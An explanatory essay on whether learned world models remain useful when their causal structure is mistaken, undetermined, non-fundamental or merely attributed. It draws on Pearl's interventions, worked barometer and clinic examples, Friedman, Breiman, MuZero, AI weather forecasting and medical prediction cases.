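# Whether a learned world model is useful when the causal structure it captures may be illusory

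## World models, causes, and four ways a causal structure can be illusory

A learned world model is a part of a trained AI system that represents the states of an environment and how they change, and that the system can use to make predictions. Robots plan with such models, and game-playing programs practise inside them. Many researchers suspect that language models also form something similar while learning to predict text. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea, which predates the field of AI, to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who wrote in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting.

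To try out alternatives, a world model seems to need an account of what depends on what, not just a record of what usually occurs together. It needs this account, called its causal structure, so that changing one thing in the model also changes the right other things. The account might be false, or the evidence might fit several other accounts equally well. Physics might contain no causes at the fundamental level for the account to describe. Or the account might exist only in people's interpretation of the network. Philosophers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about how useful a world model remains in each case.

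### Two examples, and a quarrel over the definition

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) describes a family of world models for robots. A separate, fixed network turns each camera image into a list of numbers that summarises the scene. The world model takes the recent summaries, the position of the arm and a proposed movement, and predicts the next summary. It can then use its own predictions as input to predict the result of a series of movements. To set a task, a person supplies a picture of the finished state. A search procedure tries many series of movements in the model and picks the one whose predicted end is closest to that picture.

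The training data contained 6,692 hours of recorded movements from 12 kinds of robot. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) kept the gripper closed after a grasp. With smaller models, the robot often opened the gripper and dropped the object.

Nobody builds a world model into an ordinary language model, so researchers have to look for one. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move among a few hidden states and emit a letter at each move. The letters don't directly show the current state, but someone who knows the rules of the process can use them to work out how probable each state is. The researchers gave six openly available language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 of these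 processes, chosen because the language models predicted them nearly as well as possible.

They then fitted linear readouts from the networks' internal activations to the correct state probabilities. At the best layer, the fit (R², where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. To test whether the networks used this information, they altered the activations along the directions the readouts had identified. The targeted changes left the predictions about as good as before, whereas substituting an unrelated set of state probabilities made them much worse.

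The robot model predicts what follows from a movement. The language models were trained on strings that contained no actions, and the readouts recovered an estimate of the process's current state. Researchers disagree about whether both should be called world models. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition. It proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic images or sound but need not be controllable. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotics, reports that NVIDIA includes video generation in its definition, while other groups care mainly about prediction that depends on actions.

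*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a weaker requirement. A network need only represent the current state in some non-trivial way, whether or not it can simulate actions. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) follows this definition but also requires the representation to contribute to the network's predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) is among the most demanding. It holds that a useful world model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, and that understanding should come first, with prediction serving it.

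How we define a world model affects the question of illusory causes. If correct predictions about interventions are part of what makes a world model worth having, a model with the wrong causes hardly qualifies. Under the looser definition of Li and colleagues, or the broad one at the start of this section, showing that a network has a world model does not establish whether its causal structure is sound.

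### Causal graphs, interventions and Pearl's three kinds of question

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If smoking leads to cancer by damaging cells, an arrow from smoking to cancer is correct on a graph with only those two variables, but adding cell damage to the graph replaces that arrow with a chain of two. A latent variable is one that has to be inferred because nobody observes it directly, like the hidden states in the letter strings. When a latent variable causes two of the variables on a graph, a common convention is to draw a double-headed arrow between those two.

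An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the system, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X=x). On a causal graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into X and leaves the other arrows in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the right way, so it can be a natural event, such as a gust of wind, as well as a human action.

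Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about a system into three kinds:

- Seeing: what does one observation tell us about another? An example is what a symptom reveals about a disease. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x.
- Doing: what happens if we act? If I take aspirin, will my headache go? The notation is P(y | do(x)).
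- Imagining: what would have happened otherwise? My headache has gone; would it have gone without the aspirin?

The ordering matters because someone who can answer questions about imagining can also answer questions about doing and seeing, but not necessarily the reverse. Passive observation alone, however extensive, cannot answer a question about doing. Pearl's example is a shop owner who wonders what would happen if they doubled a price. The sales records may include days when the price was high, but whatever made it high on those days may also have affected sales. Experiments do not always settle questions about imagining either, since nobody can rerun a trial on the same patients to see how they would have fared without the drug.

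Questions about imagining need a fuller description than a graph. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes the usual one, the structural causal model. It consists of outside factors with a probability distribution over them, variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the outside factors. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. To answer a question about what would have happened, we keep the outside factors as they actually were, as far as the evidence shows, and recompute the rest.

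### The barometer and the storm

A barometer's reading falls shortly before a storm because falling air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this familiar example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. We can work through it with invented numbers.

Suppose air pressure is low with probability 0.3. The barometer reads low with probability 0.9 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. A storm comes with probability 0.8 when pressure is low and 0.1 otherwise. The graph has an arrow from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm, but no arrow between the barometer and the storm.

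Start with seeing. The barometer reads low with probability

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

and a low reading and a storm come together with probability

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.223.

So P(storm | barometer low) = 0.223 / 0.34, or about 0.66. A high reading has probability 1 − 0.34 = 0.66, and a high reading and a storm occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.087. P(storm | barometer high) is therefore 0.087 / 0.66, or about 0.13, so the barometer is a good predictor of storms.

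Now suppose that someone pushes the needle down and holds it there. Before the intervention, the probability of any combination of the three variables is a product of three factors:

P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The intervention removes the middle factor, because the finger now fixes the reading, and it leaves the other two as they were. Hence

P(storm | do(barometer low)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

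The 0.31 is how often storms come on any day. Both 0.66 and 0.31 are weighted averages of the storm probabilities under low pressure (0.8) and normal pressure (0.1), with different weights. The weight on low pressure is its probability, which rises from 0.3 to about 0.79 when one observes a low reading, because the reading is evidence about pressure. It stays at 0.3 when one sets the reading by hand, since that gives no such evidence.

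Suppose next that nobody records the pressure. The data then consist of four frequencies: low reading with storm (0.223), low reading without storm (0.117), high reading with storm (0.087) and high reading without storm (0.573). A rival model has one arrow, from the barometer to the storm. In this model, the barometer reads low with probability 0.34, and a storm follows a low reading with probability 0.66 and a high reading with probability 0.13. Before rounding, these probabilities reproduce all four frequencies exactly. But the rival model has no arrow into the barometer, so intervening on the barometer removes no arrows, and the model predicts that pushing the needle down would bring a storm with probability 0.66.

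| | Pressure causes both | Barometer causes storm |
|---|---|---|
| P(storm \| barometer low) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| P(storm \| barometer high) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| P(storm \| do(barometer low)) | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| P(storm \| do(barometer high)) | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The two models make the same forecasts but disagree about the effects of intervening. They are observationally equivalent, which requires only that they give the same probabilities for everything observed, so another century of the same records would not distinguish them. No records of these two variables could have ruled out the rival, because, as Pearl points out, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable implications. Two variables joined by one arrow are the smallest such graph.

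Recording the pressure narrows down the possible causal structures but does not settle which one is right. Once the pressure is known, the barometer reading carries no further information about the storm, which counts against a direct arrow from barometer to storm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that three graphs produce this pattern of dependence. The pressure may cause both the reading and the storm. The reading may cause the pressure, which causes the storm. Or the storm may cause the pressure, which causes the reading. If the barometer did control the pressure, pushing the needle down would still bring storms with probability 0.66.

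Choosing among these requires other information, such as time order or the result of an experiment. Pearl proved that the probabilities determine a single graph if the time order of the variables is known, there are no latent common causes, and some technical conditions hold. Here it is enough to know that the pressure falls before the barometer needle does. In an experiment, a person could hold the needle down on randomly chosen days. In the long run, storms would occur on either 31 or 66 per cent of those days, depending on which structure is correct.

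The models also differ when we use them to imagine what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the barometer read low yesterday and a storm came. On the pressure model, the storm would certainly have come even if the barometer had read high, because the reading affects nothing else. On the rival model, the probabilities do not determine the answer. The days on which a storm would come despite a high reading might all be days on which one would also come after a low reading, or none of them might be. The chance that yesterday's storm would have come anyway is therefore between 0 and 0.20 (0.13 divided by 0.66), and only the functions of a full structural causal model could narrow that range.

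In the barometer case, a wrong graph leads to useless tampering. A wrong graph can also lead someone to choose the worse of two options. In an example from Park and Lee, doctors at a clinic give treatment A to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment B to everyone else. For one value of the example's free parameter, patients recover on A if they are among the youngest 40 per cent, and on B if they are among the youngest 30 per cent. Nobody given A recovers, while 37.5 per cent of those given B do. Yet giving everyone A would cure 40 per cent, and giving everyone B only 30 per cent. B looks better in the records because the patients who got A were too old to recover on either treatment.

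### Four senses of "illusory"

In the plainest sense, a causal structure is illusory when it is a mistaken structure, meaning that the model's causal claims are false. A system that inferred from the clinic's records that B works better than A would have a mistaken structure. Engineers sometimes try to prevent such errors through design. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned from recorded play how to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The researchers kept the label for the current task out of the part that predicts the next image, so that only the player's actions could directly influence those predictions. Otherwise, the model presumably might have learned to predict diamonds because the task was to find them.

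A causal structure is undetermined when the evidence fits several structures equally well. For example, records of barometer readings and storms, without pressure records, leave the causal arrows undetermined. Anyone who learns by watching usually faces this problem. Park and Lee start from the fact that observational data generally do not determine a unique causal graph.

Causal structure may be non-fundamental, meaning that causation is not part of the basic physical description of the world, as Bertrand Russell argued of physics. A complete list of the positions and motions of the air's molecules, with the laws that connect them, might not include the statement that low pressure causes storms. This worry is about what the world contains, so it would remain even if we had all the data.

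In the last sense, attributed structure, the interpreter sees a structure in the network that is not part of the network's workings. For example, someone might credit a language model with a map of the world because a readout recovers the coordinates of cities, even though much of the same information is in the words that tend to appear near the cities' names.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested that possibility with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words occur near which others. Averaged vectors for the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Language models did considerably better. Barenholtz argues that successful decoding alone cannot distinguish a map from word associations, though he does not claim that language models have no internal map. Li and colleagues also guard against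 a more general danger, which is that a "model" becomes trivially easy to find in a network if the readout can be any function.

A single system can have several of these problems at once, and people can easily confuse them, but an argument about one need not apply to the others. For example, if fundamental physics contains no causes, that is equally true of the pressure model and the barometer model, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Yet someone who holds the barometer needle will see storms on either 31 or 66 days in a hundred, depending on which model is right. Running that experiment would not settle the dispute about physics either.

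Undetermined structure is not necessarily mistaken, either. A system that never received pressure records might settle on the right graph by luck or because of a preference built into its design. Its figure for tampering, 0.31, would then be correct, although nothing in its data favoured it over 0.66. Mistaken and undetermined structure are both problems for anyone relying on the system, but a model known to be mistaken needs correcting, while an undetermined one needs a new kind of evidence, not just more of the same records.

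Attributed structure is also independent of the other senses, because it concerns the network and they concern the weather. Researchers might prove that a network computes its storm forecast from an internal variable for the barometer reading and treats the reading as a cause. That causal structure would then exist in the network but be false of the weather. Conversely, low pressure does bring storms, and an observer who knows this may read that causal structure into a network that has only stored which words go together.

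A defence of learned world models may therefore answer one worry but not another. One could argue that engineers reason well about causes that do not appear in fundamental physics. This addresses the worry about non-fundamental structure, but it would not help someone who trusted the barometer model and fixed the needle at "high" to prevent storms, because storms would still come on 31 days in a hundred.

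## The view that accurate prediction is enough

One response to all four worries is to stop asking about the causal structure. On this view, a model that keeps predicting accurately is useful, whether the causes it represents are mistaken, undetermined, missing from physics or present only in an interpreter's reading. Philosophers call the general attitude instrumentalism, because it treats a theory as an instrument for predicting and sets aside whether the theory describes anything real. The view has defenders in economics, statistics and machine learning, but they don't all mean the same thing by "prediction", and how much they can claim depends on what they mean.

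### Friedman on unrealistic assumptions

The best-known defence of this view is *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), by the economist Milton Friedman. He was answering the complaint that economic theory is unrealistic because it treats people as selfish and able to calculate pleasure and pain instantly. He replied that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. In *Essays in Positive Economics*, the book that contains the essay, he went further and claimed that important hypotheses will have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality". In his view, a good hypothesis picks out the few elements that are enough for valid predictions and omits the rest. He added that being unrealistic does not by itself make a theory significant.

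Milton Friedman's most famous example, in a passage Evonomics reprints, is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that he measures the angles, solves the equations of motion in his head and strikes the ball accordingly. Nobody believes he does this, but the hypothesis works because a player who could not somehow reach the same results would not be an expert.

Friedman also discussed the law of falling bodies, which assumes a vacuum. The law predicts the fall of a solid ball from a roof very well and the fall of a feather very badly, although neither falls in a vacuum. A false model can therefore be useful, as long as its user knows which cases it predicts well.

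But Friedman wanted economics to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, such as a new tax. These predictions include answers to what Pearl calls questions about doing. A model in which barometers cause storms would fail this test because it would wrongly predict that moving a barometer's needle could cause a storm. So Friedman's essay supports the claim that a model's inner workings need not be realistic if it predicts correctly, including under interventions, but not the stronger claim that accuracy on passively collected records is enough.

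Philosophers still dispute how much of an instrumentalist Milton Friedman was. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki argues that the elements of Friedman's 1953 essay are ambiguous and inconsistent, and that a reader can rework them into a realist position. Paul Hoyningen-Huene thinks "instrumentalist or realist?" is the wrong question to ask about the essay.

### Breiman's two cultures

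The statistician Leo Breiman came closer to the stronger claim. When he returned to university research after thirteen years as a consultant, he was dismayed by what he found. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture, where he placed 98 per cent of the profession, assume a formula for how nature produced the data, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on cases not used to fit it.

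One of Breiman's consulting projects illustrates his view. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to work out its structure. Breiman had the mass spectra (records of the weights of a molecule's fragments) of 30,000 compounds with known structures. He fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The tree relied on some knowledge of chemistry, since Breiman drew its questions from research on the hallmarks of chlorine in such spectra. An earlier project to predict ozone in Los Angeles from over 450 weather variables had failed because it raised too many false alarms.

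Breiman's main argument against data models was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. He argued that the usual tests of fit are too weak to show that the two match. One consequence is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and generally many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

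This resembles undetermined structure, except that Breiman's rival equations predict about equally well on limited data, while observationally equivalent models agree exactly on what will be observed. If 32 networks are equally accurate, there seems little reason to believe the causal story that one of them suggests, but all of them can be used for prediction. Combining rival models can even improve accuracy. On a standard test of recognising letters, a single decision tree had an error rate of 12.4 per cent, and a "forest" of many trees that vote had an error rate of 3.4 per cent. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised seeking accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

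The statisticians David Cox and Brad Efron replied in the same issue. Cox accepted that a black box may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings, where new cases resemble the old ones. But he wrote that people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data, for example how a 10 per cent cut in the medical use of X-rays would affect cancer rates in the United States. Efron thought that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". He wrote that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses, but that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes.

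Cox's X-ray question is about the effect of an intervention, which Breiman's criterion of predictive accuracy does not address. The theory of algorithmic modelling assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and a test on held-out cases checks accuracy only under that assumption. Returning to data modelling would not necessarily help. Pearl recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he first took Breiman to be separating models that describe data from causal models of the process that generates them, but the formulas Breiman criticised were often descriptive too.

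### Models that need only get values right

A similar idea shaped reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from that state on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the system uses its world model only to calculate values, errors that leave the values unchanged do no harm.

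Grimm, Barreto and colleagues made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Take a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function v that assigns a number to each state. One step of planning from state s computes

E[r + γ v(s′)],

the expected sum of the immediate reward r and the discounted number assigned to the next state s′, where γ is the discount. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both. With small sets, many inaccurate models qualify. As the sets grow, fewer do, and in the limit only a correct model of the environment's dynamics remains.

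The most famous system of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). MuZero's planner worked without the rules of the games. Its network turned the board or screen into an internal state, and the researchers trained it to predict, for a series of moves, the reward, the value and the move that its own search would favour. Training did not require the internal state to resemble the board. MuZero still matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which planned with the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

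MuZero is good evidence that a useful world model can leave out most of the world, but weaker evidence that it can leave out causal structure. MuZero learned from the results of its own moves, so its reward predictions were about the effects of acting, at least for moves like those it had tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that MuZero's model evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly, which limits how much planning can further improve its play.

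### Loftus on causal models as tools

Some pragmatists extend the same tolerance to causal models. *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism* (Loftus, 2024) argues that we should judge any model by whether it is useful for a certain purpose, not by whether it is correct. Someone programming a self-driving car can rely on classical mechanics, and the fact that it is "wrong" would matter only if the program were also going to steer rockets at close to the speed of light. Loftus likewise treats a causal model as a tool for hypothetical reasoning, which one can decide to use without declaring it true.

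This view makes mistaken structure less worrying, because a graph with some wrong arrows may still be useful for a decision that does not depend on those arrows. It also weakens the worry about fundamental physics, because a tool need not be part of the basic description of the world.

Loftus, however, does not think prediction alone is enough. He complains that researchers hold predictive models to too low a standard, because people usually want causal conclusions and act as if they had them. He cites a review of the observational studies that four leading medical journals published in 2010. The authors recommended a medical practice in 56 per cent of the studies, and in only 14 per cent of those did they call for a randomised trial to confirm the result. A causal model at least makes the assumptions visible, so an experiment can prove them wrong.

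Judging a model by its purpose therefore doesn't settle whether that purpose requires the model to capture causes. We need an account of what goes into a decision to settle that.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs only the chance of rain.

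Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (here, rain), and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which depends on both. (This π has nothing to do with the policies of reinforcement learning.) The effect on the payoff of a small change in the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Its size usually depends on the outcome. For example, an umbrella is very useful in a downpour but a nuisance on a dry day. The decision-maker therefore has to predict the outcome, Y, to work out this term, which Kleinberg and colleagues label "prediction".

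They label the rest "causation". The factor ∂π/∂Y is how much the payoff changes when the outcome changes, and they assume the decision-maker knows this. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge.

An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and only the prediction term remains. In the simplified example, a rain dance can help only by causing rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero, which leaves only the causation term.

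Accurate prediction is enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of inconvenience and getting soaked is 4. The expected inconvenience of leaving the umbrella at home is 4 times the probability of rain, so it is worth carrying whenever that probability exceeds 25 per cent. Any model that gives the right probability therefore leads to the right decision, even if its causal structure is wrong. Now suppose that rain follows 60 per cent of rain dances but comes on only 20 per cent of other days, because the dancers wait for clouds. The dance predicts rain but does not cause it, so paying for one on a clear day would waste money.

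An umbrella decision depends only on the predicted outcome, so the model's coefficients don't have to be causal or even unbiased. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of two estimated coefficients, 1 ± 0.001 and 4 ± 10. The second is so uncertain that shrinking it towards zero could well improve the forecasts, although 4 remains the best unbiased estimate. Machine learning practitioners deliberately accept this bias for better forecasts, and they choose how far to shrink the coefficients by testing on held-out data.

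The researchers' real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it makes sense only for patients who live long enough to benefit. The researchers took 98,090 people who had the operation in 2010 and fitted a model to 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims. They then predicted who among the rest would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2 per cent did. Among the 1 per cent the model rated riskiest, the death rate was 43.5 per cent according to the article's table, though its text gives 56 per cent. The researchers estimate that giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile operations a year, but would delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

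This counts as an umbrella problem only if surgery has little effect on deaths in the period studied. The researchers therefore left out the first month, when some deaths might be complications of the operation. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk might have had the most to gain from surgery. Indicators of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

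Later work suggests that problems of this kind are common and valuable. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on algorithms used in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each algorithm provided large benefits at no net cost. They took this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, not for immediate expansion. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied American bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They conclude that machine learning is valuable there only if its users are clear about how predictions connect to decisions and can estimate without bias what would have happened under different decisions.

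### Weather forecasting as the best case

People who consult a weather forecast can't change the weather, so almost every decision that relies on one, such as whether to carry an umbrella, requires only an accurate prediction. Learned models have been very successful at forecasting the weather. A typical model takes the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses its own output as the next input. Its designers train it on about 40 years of reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model, without writing in the laws of motion.

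*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned weather models outperform the best physics-based models on a wide range of common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power, and that leading forecasting centres are putting them into operation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model rather than in place of it. Learned models are trained on reanalysis data, which come partly from a physics-based model, so the training data already contain a good deal of physics.

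#### Does a learned model respond physically?

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested whether the weather model Pangu-Weather had learned atmospheric dynamics or only patterns that reduce forecast error. They started from an average of many seasons, which is smoother than any real day in the training data, and adjusted the model so that this average state did not change over time. Then they disturbed it in one place and observed the effects. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance spreads at limited speeds. Training did not impose those limits on the model, and the researchers expected the whole globe to respond at once.

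It did not. They ran four experiments:

- Steady heating of 0.1 degrees a day over part of the tropics produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near the heat source. A train of waves then spread out of the tropics and grew over 20 days.
- A trough of low pressure high over the western North Pacific in winter developed over four days into storms with realistic structure.
- A dip of 100 metres in the height of one pressure surface, with no wind to match, set the air moving inwards. By three hours the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise. By six hours it blew nearly parallel to the contours, as the Earth's rotation should make it do at that latitude.
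- Weak areas of low pressure in the subtropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hectopascals deep. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a disturbance that had grown rapidly decayed instead.

These are interventions on the model's version of the atmosphere, including one (the removal of all moisture) that no weather record could contain. The model's responses were qualitatively correct, even though it had been trained only to predict. This is encouraging for predictivists because it suggests that a model that predicts well can also respond correctly to some interventions. However, the evidence is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam chose the tests by judgement and did not run a physics-based model for comparison.

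Hassanzadeh and colleagues later found, however, that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect, the very fast initial growth that tiny disturbances should show in a chaotic atmosphere. They also trained models to predict past weather from present weather, which should be practically impossible because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. One of these models stayed skilful to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the matching forward model.

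They trace both oddities, and much of the models' accuracy, to the coarseness of the training data. Data at intervals of many hours leave out the small, fast motions through which errors multiply, so a model can learn the average effect of those motions without reproducing their instability. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for different time steps. Its 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. Its 1-hour network behaved more like a physical simulation when disturbed, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

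The 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day, but a simplified mathematical system that the researchers also studied suggests that errors accumulating over more steps are not the whole explanation. In that system, shortening the time step made little difference to models given only the large-scale variables. Models given all the variables, at the shortest step, reproduced the rapid growth of errors, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

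This is perhaps the best evidence a predictivist has. When forecasting large-scale weather some days ahead, making the model more faithful to the physics can make it worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not conclude that physics is unnecessary. They suspect that the missing small scales may be one reason learned models struggle with unprecedented extremes, and they worry more about climate projections, which estimate how the atmosphere would respond to conditions that have not yet occurred.

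#### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested such extremes directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A grey swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is absent from the training record. The researchers trained several versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on the full record and another on the record without tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the intensity scale. They then tested each version's forecasts of Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

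The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately. Yet its global weather forecasts were about as accurate as the full version's, so an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this failure. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did better and had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

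Later results are mixed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) is more favourable to AI models. It evaluated three leading models that produce probabilities instead of single forecasts, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational AI models improved on the European Centre's physics-based ensemble by a proportionally larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, because the models had trained on the ordinary record, which includes strong storms.

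Other researchers use learned models to produce extremes. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that a rainstorm generator trained without the longest and most intense events still produced many storms in the withheld range. This shows that a learned model can go beyond the data it was trained on. But producing a plausible extreme storm differs from forecasting that a particular storm will become extreme. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would make it turn west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Their altered storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Whether the real atmosphere could produce such a storm depends on the disputed question of whether the weather model is right outside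 the range of past experience.

Even when nobody can influence the outcome, someone who values a model only for its predictions has some reason to care about causes. A model that captured the real mechanism of cyclone growth should be able to forecast a storm stronger than any it has seen, while a model that has learned only the patterns in past storms may not. Evacuation plans depend most on forecasts of the strongest storms.

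### When predictions change what they predict

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the standard example used to warn against relying on accuracy. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.

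Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that lowered their risk. The researchers chose the less accurate logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what similar patterns the neural network might have learned.

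Admission to hospital is largely what Kleinberg and colleagues call a rain dance, since its purpose is to change the outcome. The records gave the risk of death for patients with asthma under the care they normally received. The hospital needed a different number, their risk under do(treat at home).

The pneumonia model never harmed anyone, because its developers noticed the problem. A hospital that uses a harmful model may not notice the harm, because the model's accuracy may not fall. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm a group of patients when doctors act on its predictions and still separate those who do well from those who do badly as successfully as before.

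In an invented example, half of a hospital's cancer patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. All of them have always received radiotherapy, and one year later 40 per cent of the fast group and 70 per cent of the slow group are alive. A model learns these figures exactly. The hospital then decides to withhold radiotherapy from patients whose predicted chance of survival is under 50 per cent, to spare them a gruelling treatment. But radiotherapy works especially well on fast-growing tumours, and without it only 10 per cent of those patients survive the year. The table compares this policy with one that gives the fast group extra care, which raises their survival to 60 per cent.

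| Policy | Fast group alive | Slow group alive | All alive | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as before | 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Withhold radiotherapy from the fast group | 10% | 70% | 40% | 0.81 |
| Give the fast group extra care | 60% | 70% | 65% | 0.55 |

(Ties count as half in the AUC.) The harmful policy makes the model look much better, because the patients it marked as likely to die now do die, while the beneficial policy makes it look almost worthless.

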